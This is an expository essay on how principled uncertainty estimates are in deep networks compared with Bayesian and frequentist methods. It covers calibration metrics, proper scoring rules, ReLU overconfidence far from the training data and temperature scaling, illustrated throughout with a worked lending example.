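# Uncertainty in deep learning and in Bayesian modelling, and what it means for risk-averse decisions

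## What makes an uncertainty estimate principled?

Uncertainty quantification attaches a measure of doubt to a prediction, such as a 30% chance of rain or a credit model's probability of default. Bayesian statistics treats probability as a degree of belief and derives the uncertainty in a prediction from assumptions that the modeller writes down beforehand. Deep learning fits very large networks to data, and its users mostly read the probability directly from the network's output. Lenders, insurers and doctors encounter both kinds of estimate and have to decide how far to rely on them.

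A lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 2%. The loan is $10,000, earns $400 if the applicant repays, and is a total loss otherwise. At a 2% risk the lender expects to gain $192, but at 6% the expected loss is $224. The break-even point is a little under 4%, so the lender needs a good reason to believe the 2%. That reason could be a record of past applicants with the same score, a derivation from assumptions the lender accepts, or a theorem about how often the method errs. The figure looks the same in every case. *Model-free generalized fiducial inference* (2023) makes this point with an algorithm that reports 95% confidence when it identifies a need for adjuvant therapy (treatment given on top of the main one). Several accepted notions of confidence fit that output, and they carry different guarantees about future patients, or none.

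### What the model outputs

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as income or months in arrears. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to each sum (commonly, replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the thousands or billions, starting from random values. An algorithm repeatedly measures how badly the outputs fit the known outcomes in the training data and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the fit. Training produces one set of weights, and the lender sees only the prediction from that set. Another random start would have led to another set, which might fit the old loans equally well and give the new applicant 5%.

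A network that chooses between outcomes usually ends by turning its final sums into positive numbers that add up to one, here 0.02 for default and 0.98 for repayment. That pair is a *predictive distribution*, the probabilities a model assigns to every possible outcome of a new case. For a quantity such as the amount lost, the distribution is a curve. Some methods instead output a *prediction set*, a set of outcomes with a stated probability of containing the true one, such as "a loss between $0 and $3,000, with probability 90%". Either is more useful than a bare yes or no, because the model has no information about the stakes. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives the example of a couple marrying outdoors, who may hire a tent at a 20% chance of rain, while somebody going for a stroll can ignore it.

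### Calibration, and why it is not enough

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happen in the long run. Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, so a single applicant's outcome can't refute a forecast that they had a 2% chance of defaulting.

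A network rarely outputs exactly the same number twice, so testing calibration means grouping similar forecasts. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts N cases into B bins according to the stated probability:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\bar c_b$ is their average stated probability, and $\bar y_b$ is the fraction in which the event happened. If 800 applicants have an average stated probability of default of 1% and 1% of them default, while another 200 have an average of 6% and 9% of them default, the ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006.

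Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists seven weaknesses of this measure. The one that matters most for a figure like 2% is that when probabilities are small, the error is small too, even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor. A model that gives every applicant 2% when 6% default has an ECE of only 0.04, yet on the loan above that error turns every expected gain into an expected loss. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also notes that errors in opposite directions within one bin may cancel. With more than two outcomes, the common version of ECE set out in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) compares only the network's confidence in its top choice with how often that choice is right, so it doesn't check the small probabilities of the bad outcomes.

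A deeper problem is that a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between cases. Dawid observed that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the loan and 20 of them would default. Model A gives everyone the base rate of 2%, so its ECE is zero, but it does not distinguish between applicants. Model B gives 8% to 200 applicants, of whom 16 would default, and 0.5% to the other 800, of whom 4 would. Its ECE is also zero. A lender using Model A can only accept everybody, for a total gain of $192,000, whereas one using Model B can reject the 200 higher-risk applicants and gain $278,400.

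The *Brier score*, which began in weather forecasting, separates the two models. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is the average squared distance between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that always stating a base rate $q$ gives a score of $q(1-q)$. Model A therefore scores 0.0196, and Model B scores about 0.0187. The gap is small because defaults are rare, but it corresponds to $86,400.

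Foster and Hart (2022) give a starker example in *Calibeating*. Rain falls every other day. One forecaster gives 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, and a colleague gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The score splits exactly into a calibration part and a *refinement* part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. A forecaster who gave 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones would score 1/16, all of it calibration error. Changing those forecasts to 100% and 0% would remove the error. The colleague's score is all refinement, and no other constant forecast would lower it. Foster and Hart also cite an earlier theorem by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather, and they conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise.

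The Brier score is an example of a *proper scoring rule*, a score for probability forecasts that is best in expectation when the forecaster reports its true belief. The algebra is short. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ and states $c$ expects a score of

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $c=p$. ECE has no such property: a forecaster who could tell the 8% applicants from the 0.5% ones could report 2% for all of them and lose nothing.

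All of these scores describe the cases in the test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it is later applied to, as when a lender's records stop just before a recession. Even if a model's ECE is near zero on loans from the good years, 6% of loans could default the year after. In their survey of methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

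### Noise and ignorance

A model may give two loan applicants the same 2% chance of default for different reasons. One resembles thousands of past borrowers, about 2% of whom defaulted. The other works in a trade that hardly appears in the records, so the model's 2% is an extrapolation. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread of outcomes that would remain even with the best possible model for the available inputs. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% but little trust in it for lack of data.

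The same work concedes that someone who must decide immediately may not care where the uncertainty comes from. A lender who can ask for more documents or pass the case to a person has more reason to care.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs. In Henning's coin-toss example, if nobody measures the throw, 50/50 is the best prediction anyone can make, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If an instrument records the throw, physics determines how the coin lands, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because the physics must be learned from data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from a similar example that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention. *Uncertainty in Physics and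 AI* (2026) observes that a richer model may find structure in what a simple model treats as noise. For the lender, if two applicants with the same income and arrears behave differently, the difference is noise. Adding their monthly bank transactions may make part of it predictable, though the model then has far more to learn from the same number of loans. Uncertainty labelled "mostly aleatoric" may therefore still be reducible with more inputs or a richer model.

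*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. It compares the dispute over which uncertainty is reducible to the one between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians.

### Two meanings of "principled"

Gillis and Trappenberg write that conventional networks "lack principled uncertainty quantification" and call the Bayesian treatment of networks "the most principled framework". The word "principled" is common in this literature and has at least two meanings.

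An uncertainty estimate is principled in one sense if it is coherent, meaning that it follows from stated assumptions by the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the classic argument for obeying those rules with a betting example. Someone has a degree of belief of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than one. They should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Buying both costs $105 and returns $100 whatever happens, a sure loss of $5. Bayesians put this kind of consistency first. They begin with a *prior*, the probabilities given to a model's possible parameter values before seeing the data, and use Bayes' rule to update it to a *posterior*, the probabilities after seeing the data.

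Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, so two lenders with the same data can reach different figures without either being wrong by that standard. Coherence also does not guarantee calibration. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. He saw this as a problem for the theory, since real forecasters are rarely that well calibrated. This certainty is justified when the forecaster's assumptions include the process that generates the data, and the forecasts then do become calibrated under fairly mild conditions.

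The other idea, which frequentists put first, is a guarantee about long-run error rates. A method for producing 90% prediction sets has this guarantee if at least 90% of its sets contain the true outcome over repeated use under fixed conditions. Conformal prediction, which can add such sets to any model, offers this kind of guarantee, as do confidence intervals. Neyman (1977), who had introduced confidence intervals forty years earlier, recounted with amusement an exchange in which an authority on "subjectivistic" statistics tells a working statistician that they are discredited. Trivedi and Nord (2025) stress in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee applies to the procedure and not to any single result. This makes it weaker than it sounds, because a procedure could meet a 90% guarantee by randomly returning every possible outcome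 nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise, although its sets would give no useful information.

An uncertainty estimate can have one of these two properties without the other. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that Bayesian prediction intervals may lack guaranteed long-run coverage. In *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) describe a trade-off between the valid long-run behaviour of frequentist methods and the valid updating of beliefs in Bayesian ones. The two approaches tend to agree when the model is right and has few parameters for the amount of data, because the data then outweigh the prior. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, so the choice of approach matters for them.

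Trivedi and Nord list empirical reliability separately from formal guarantees because a network may be well calibrated on last year's loans even if no theory justifies its probabilities.

### The argument to examine

With these terms in place, it is possible to state an argument that links the mathematics to the habits of cautious institutions:

1. Ordinary deep networks have neither property. Their probabilities do not follow from stated assumptions by the rules of probability, and they come with no guarantee about long-run errors.
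2. Bayesian models have the first property, coherence.
3. Sectors that fear large losses, such as banking, insurance and medicine, have therefore preferred simple statistical models.

The claims about networks and Bayesian models are technical and can be tested by mathematics and experiment. The claim about banks, insurers and hospitals is historical, and its "therefore" makes it causal too. The models in question are mostly *interpretable models*, simple enough for a person to follow how each input affects the output, and many of them are not Bayesian. The argument holds only if these institutions chose them partly because they wanted principled uncertainty, though regulation, cost, habit and the need to explain a refusal may also have influenced the choice.

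## Why does a trained neural network not measure its own uncertainty?

To output a 2% risk of default for a loan applicant, a network uses the one set of weights picked in training to turn the applicant's details into scores, then applies a fixed formula to turn the scores into probabilities. None of these steps, including training, measures how relevant the training data are to this applicant.

### One set of weights out of many

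Training usually maximises the *likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to the outcomes in the training data. In practice the algorithm minimises an equivalent quantity, the *cross-entropy loss*. For N loans with outcomes $y_i$ (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) and stated default probabilities $c_i$, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

At a stated risk of 2%, a borrower who repays adds 0.02 to the sum and one who defaults adds 3.9.

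Training ends with the best-fitting weights it found and keeps no record of others that fit nearly as well. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) states that methods of this kind do not assess the variance of the possible solutions. Its simplest example uses maximum likelihood without a network. After one observation of an event with two possible outcomes, maximum likelihood gives the observed outcome a probability of 1, with a variance of 0. A lender who used this method and had records of only one beekeeper, who repaid, would be certain that the next beekeeper will repay.

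In a network the runners-up may fit exactly as well as the winner. Suppose a lender predicts default from one input $x$, the applicant's debt as a multiple of annual income, and every past borrower had a value between 0 and 3. A tiny network has two *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, and it computes the score

$$s(x)=\max(0,x)-w\,\max(0,x-3)-1$$

A high score means a high risk of default. For every past borrower the second unit outputs zero, so the score is $x-1$ whatever the weight $w$ is, and every value of $w$ has the same likelihood. For a new applicant with debts of ten times their income, the choice matters a great deal:

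| Weight $w$ | Score at $x=10$ | Stated risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | −5 | 0.7% |

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight only if a small change in it would alter the fit. Here it never moves $w$ from its random starting value, so the lender gets one of these figures with no sign that the others were possible. Such an applicant might be close to bankruptcy or rich in assets with little income, or the entry might be a typing error, and the lender can't tell which from the records. Many practitioners add a penalty on large weights, which would pull $w$ towards zero and the prediction towards the top row, but no borrower data supports that shift.

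### From scores to probabilities

A network that chooses among K outcomes computes a score $s_k$ for each and applies the *softmax* function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

With two outcomes and a single score, this becomes $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which was used to calculate the percentages in the table. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3.9 gives the lender's 2%.

Softmax turns the network's scores into positive numbers that add up to one, whatever the input. A network trained to sort chest X-rays into three diseases will divide 100% among those three diseases even if it is given a photograph of a shoe. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 1 and 3 give the same 12% and 88% as scores of 101 and 103. If unfamiliar inputs happened to produce low scores for every outcome, softmax would remove that information.

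*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) points out that softmax is the correct way to turn scores into probabilities for a network trained on cross-entropy. But the probabilities can be no better than the scores, and training constrains the scores only near the training cases.

### Why the scores keep growing

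The loss pushes scores upwards even when the network already classifies a training case correctly. If a case has a score of $s$ in favour of its true outcome, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. This is 0.127 at a score of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, doubling the weights and offsets of its last layer doubles every score and lowers the loss without changing any classification.

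*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses linear classifiers, which compute one weighted sum of the inputs. If some choice of weights classifies all the training data correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights then grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the two classes, which helps to explain why practitioners keep training long after the model stops making errors on the training data.

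In the same work, Soudry and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the share of held-out images that the network misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the cross-entropy loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but was much more confident in the ones it still made. Soudry and colleagues advise people to watch the error rate, not the loss, when deciding how long to train. That is sensible for sorting photographs but bad advice for a lender, who multiplies the probability by $10,000 and needs it to be right. The theorem extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer, so the evidence here for ordinary deep networks is the experiment.

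Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that more data does not always repair the damage to calibration. They study logistic regression, which applies the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and assume that the outcomes follow such a model and are partly random. When there are more weights than training cases, some choice of weights classifies every training case correctly, even those whose outcomes were due to chance. If gradient descent then runs to the end, its calibration error stays above a fixed positive amount as the sample grows, whereas if it stops at the right moment, the error shrinks towards zero. In the proof, the right moment depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so practitioners have to look for it with held-out data.

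Current classifiers give high scores to their top choices. *ADS-C* (2026) reports that its well-trained CIFAR-10 network gives its top choice a median probability above 0.99999. Whether such probabilities are justified depends on how often the network is right, which has to be measured.

### Far from the data

Hein and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the problem becomes extreme as inputs move away from the training data. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is therefore a single linear function of its inputs plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within one region the scores are

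$$f(x)=Vx+a,$$

where $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each outcome. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it later. After finitely many crossings the line enters a last region and stays there. From then on the gap between the scores of outcomes $k$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j),$$

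which changes in proportion to $\alpha$. For almost every $x$, one outcome pulls ahead of all the others and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem's only condition on the network is that no two rows of $V$ are identical.

The lender's network with $w=0$ has a score of $x-1$ for all positive $x$. It gives a default risk of 50% at $x=1$, 88% at $x=3$, where the data end, and 99.99% at $x=10$. The odds of default therefore rise from 7 to 1 at $x=3$ to 8,100 to 1 at $x=10$, where the lender has never had a borrower. With $w=2$, the score falls beyond $x=3$, and the predicted risk becomes just as extreme in the other direction, approaching zero. Only $w=1$ avoids this, because its score stays flat after $x=3$. A flat score violates the condition on the rows, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

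Adjusting the probabilities afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the probability at $x=10$ from 99.99% to 98.9%, but the probability reaches 99.99% again at $x=19$.

The theorem describes a limit, but pixel values can't grow forever, so Hein and colleagues tested how much scaling was needed in practice. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network gave some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, nearly all still received more than 95% confidence. Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test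 images and 80% on house numbers. That 80% is still high, since none of the network's ten classes is a house number and every answer was therefore wrong.

Debts, incomes and dates have no such natural ceiling, and a single unusual input can make a network overconfident. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, prove that confidence also tends to 1 when only some of the inputs grow, because the fixed inputs then act like a constant added in the first layer. Their example is a patient with scans and disease scores from 2005 to 2008 who has a new scan in 2025. Even if the new brain scan is unremarkable, the 17-year gap alone could lead a network to put almost all its probability on one stage of the disease.

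Changing the architecture can help, but does not always. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines a network built from GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. A single GELU flattens out on one side, yet the measured output of the whole network diverged on both sides of the data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input moves. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size. The proof is for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, and the results of small experiments are consistent with it. However, a bounded score can still be high. If it levels off at 9, the stated probability is 99.99% from there on.

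Hein and colleagues also give an example of a network that behaves as desired. In a *radial basis function* network, the scores depend on how close an input is to the training points and fade to zero with distance, so the probabilities approach equal values. High confidence far from the data therefore results from the way people build most networks and is not a necessary part of learning from data.

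### Why classical standard errors do not carry over

A logistic regression with ten coefficients also comes from maximum likelihood and also extrapolates along a straight line. The difference is that statisticians can attach a standard error to its output. They look at the shape of the likelihood around its peak. If a small change in a coefficient makes the fit much worse, the data pin that coefficient down, and if the fit hardly changes, a wide range of values is compatible with the data. For ten coefficients this curvature fills a ten-by-ten table, the *information matrix*:

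$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ lists the inputs of borrower $i$ and $p_i$ is the fitted probability. The inverse of $I$ approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients, and the standard error of the score for a new applicant with inputs $x$ is $\sqrt{x^{\top}I^{-1}x}$.

In the simplest case, the model has one coefficient and gives every borrower the same risk. If 20 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, the estimate is 2%, the score is −3.89, and $I$ is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{19.6}$, or 0.23, and the 95% interval for the risk runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. If 2 of 100 defaulted, the estimate is again 2%, but the interval runs from 0.5% to 7.6%. A network that outputs only the 2% doesn't show this difference. The $10,000 loan breaks even at a risk of a little under 4%, so the lender with 1,000 records can go ahead,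 while the one with 100 has reason to hesitate.

Standard errors do not solve the problem of extrapolation, however. Suppose the lender fits a logistic regression to 100 borrowers spread evenly between debt ratios of 0 and 3, and gets the same score of $x-1$. The standard error of the score grows from about 0.5 at $x=3$ to 2.4 at $x=10$, yet the 95% interval for the risk at $x=10$ still starts at about 98.7%. This is because the interval accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients but not about the form of the model, so it assumes that the score continues in a straight line beyond the data.

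Even this limited calculation fails for a large network, because it needs a likelihood with a single peak that curves downwards in every direction. In the example with two units, the likelihood is completely flat in $w$, so the matrix has no inverse. The matrix also has no inverse whenever there are more weights than cases. In a network with one score, each loan adds curvature in only one direction, so with 10,000 weights and 1,000 loans, at least 9,000 directions have no curvature. High confidence makes the problem worse, because a borrower whom the network fits with a probability of 0.99999 has a factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ of about 0.00001 and adds almost nothing to $I$.

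More data would not fully solve this, because different weights can give exactly the same function. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives the example of a ReLU, where multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Unlike the choice of $w$, this redundancy does not affect predictions, but it still leaves the matrix without an inverse.

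Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameter values always give different distributions and the information matrix is positive definite, and *singular* otherwise (*The Local Learning Coefficient*, 2023). In singular models, maximum-likelihood estimates do not approach a normal distribution around the true value, even as the amount of data grows (Watanabe, *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, 2007). The usual 95% intervals assume that they do. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues therefore argue that classical inference does not apply to neural networks, which are singular.

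### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

A good counterargument is that cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough data should learn the true frequency of default for each kind of applicant. Its probabilities would then be calibrated without standard errors or Bayesian methods.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that minimising a proper loss can fail to produce calibration when the model is too simple. In their example, half the cases belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can't reproduce those steps, and the smooth curve that minimises the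 loss is badly calibrated. Predicting 50% for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no gentle adjustment of its outputs would lower the expected loss by much. For squared error, if the best such adjustment lowers the loss by no more than 0.0001, their measure of calibration error is at most 0.01. Suppose a network gives some applicants a 2% chance of default, and 6% of them go on to default. Moving those outputs towards 6% would lower the loss, and a few extra layers could learn to do that. Błasiok and colleagues infer, without proving it, that a deep network trained until no such easy gains remain should be nearly calibrated.

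The theorem concerns the expected loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. The two losses diverge when a network fits a small data set perfectly, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Soudry and colleagues. They stay close when there is so much data that the network trains on each example only once, as many large language models do. Błasiok and colleagues think this may explain why older image classifiers were poorly calibrated and many newer networks are not.

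Even in the best case, the guarantee covers average behaviour on cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A small group hardly affects that average. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 works in an unusual trade with a true default risk of 6%, and the network predicts 2%. Correcting the error would lower the average cross-entropy by about 0.00003, compared with a loss of about 0.098 from predicting a base rate of 2% for everyone. The error therefore has almost no effect on training, but the lender can expect to lose $224 on every such loan.

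The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the training distribution. In the lender's network, all values of $w$ have the same expected loss on debt ratios between 0 and 3. Even with unlimited data from that range, a proper scoring rule therefore doesn't favor a default risk of 99.99% over one of 0.7% at a ratio of 10.

Grefsrud and colleagues generated points in a plane from two overlapping classes, so that they could calculate the true class probability at every point, and trained four kinds of neural model designed to estimate their own uncertainty. All four were reasonably well calibrated where the data were dense. At more than twenty times the distance of nearly all the training points, most of the ReLU versions gave probabilities close to 1 with a reported uncertainty close to 0. At the sparse edges of the two main data sets, the networks' extrapolation happened to match the true frequencies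 almost perfectly in one set but not in the other, and the reported uncertainty did not reflect the difference.

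## How closely do networks' stated probabilities match what happens?

A network's probabilities can be accurate even if nothing in its training guarantees it. Researchers can check by comparing a few thousand predictions with the outcomes. They have done this most often with image classifiers, because large collections of labelled photographs are freely available.

### Image classifiers in 2017

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old network, a five-layer LeNet, with a new one, a 110-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85%. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its confidence was far above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.53%. Across 19 combinations of network and data set, covering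 photographs, news articles and film reviews, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. It was below 1% only on two data sets where the networks made very few mistakes and so had little room for overconfidence.

The poor calibration surprised Guo and colleagues, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two outcomes. Guo and colleagues varied one feature at a time and found that the expected calibration error (ECE) rose with more layers, wider layers and batch normalisation, a technique that rescales values inside the network during training. The ECE fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and it kept falling well past the point where more weight decay stopped improving accuracy. A team that tunes its network only for accuracy will therefore tend to choose settings that make the probabilities worse.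 Guo and colleagues were careful not to claim that any of these features causes the problem.

### Temperature scaling

A simple correction removed most of the error. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The outcome with the highest score keeps the highest probability, so the accuracy doesn't change. The procedure has four steps:

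1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on a *validation set*, cases with known outcomes that it did not train on, and record the scores.
3. Find the value of $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those cases.
4. Divide the scores of all future cases by that value.

Suppose a lender has a validation set of 1,000 past loans. The network gives 900 of them a score of −5, which means a predicted default risk of 0.7%, and the other 100 a score of −2, which means 11.9%. But 31 of the 900 defaulted (3.4%), as did 21 of the 100 (21%).

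| Temperature | Stated risk at a score of −5 | Stated risk at a score of −2 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 11.9% | 0.216 |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 20.9% | 0.186 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 26.9% | 0.201 |

The best temperature is 1.5, which lowers the ECE from about 3.4% to almost zero. It also raises the predicted risk on the $10,000 loan that earns $400 from 0.7% to 3.4%, which reduces the lender's expected gain from about $330 to about $42.

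In this example, one number corrects both groups because the network's scores are too large by the same factor everywhere. Real networks are surprisingly similar. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate factor for each class, the fitted factors were nearly equal. A more flexible correction, which mixes all the scores together, overfitted the 5,000 validation images of CIFAR-100 and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. We would also expect a common factor if the scores are too large because they all grow late in training.

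Guo and colleagues state the condition for all this: the training, validation and test cases come from the same distribution.

### Unfamiliar data in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that condition fails. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. They compared a plain network with several corrections, including temperature scaling and *deep ensembles*, which average the predictions of several networks with different random starts. The results for CIFAR-10 show the spread of the ECE over the distorted versions of the test set:

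| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling did best under mild distortion. It also helped under severe distortion, but still left an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 18 percentage points at the upper quartile.

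One of the data sets used by Ovadia and colleagues resembles a lender's records more than photographs do. It has 37 million online advertisements, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, which networks use to predict whether somebody clicks. They imitated change over time by replacing some of the categories with random new ones. Here temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and also worsened the Brier score. Ovadia and colleagues do not explain why, but this can happen if a network is slightly underconfident on the validation set. The best temperature is then below 1, so the correction makes the network more confident on unfamiliar data, when it should be less confident.

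The lender's example shows why no choice of $T$ solves the problem. Suppose a recession raises the default rate among applicants with a score of −5 to 8%. The network and temperature have not changed, so the stated risk is still 3.4%, and the lender expects to gain $42 per loan but will lose $432 on average. A temperature of about 2.05 would give 8%, but the lender can calculate it only after the new loans have defaulted.

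Even then, temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every applicant. An applicant with an ordinary income and few debts may get a score of −5 because thousands of similar borrowers repaid. Another, with debts of ten times their income, may get −5 only because the network's random starting weights happened to make it extrapolate that way. Temperature scaling uses only the score, so it gives both applicants the same probability at every value of $T$.

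### Newer architectures in 2021

Four years after the warning about modern networks, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, repeated the measurements on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best recent networks were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older ones, without any correction. Two families stood out, the Vision Transformer, which applies a design from language models to images, and the MLP-Mixer, which uses only simple fully connected layers. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNets. The calibration of both families also deteriorated more slowly on distorted images.

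Minderer and colleagues ruled out some possible causes. The amount of training data made little difference. For one ResNet design, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 whether the first stage of training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Within most families, the larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on familiar images, as in 2017, but a lower one on heavily distorted images. That leaves the architecture as the most likely explanation, though they call this speculation. The claim that modern networks are badly calibrated is no longer generally true.

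They also found that, for one set of ResNets, whether the more accurate networks had a lower or higher ECE depended on the number of bins used to calculate it. This happens because chance produces a gap between confidence and accuracy even when a network is perfectly calibrated. In a bin of 100 cases, that gap averages about 4 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50%, but under 2 points if it is 95%. Using many small bins therefore makes accurate networks look better calibrated, relative to weaker ones, than they are. The ranking of families still held under the Brier score, which doesn't use bins.

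When a person can take over doubtful cases at a fixed cost, a more accurate network can be cheaper to use than a better calibrated one. In a comparison of two ResNets, one had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network was cheaper unless people took over more than about 70% of the cases. This result assumes that every error costs the same, so it may not hold for a lender who loses $10,000 on one kind of mistake and $400 on the other.

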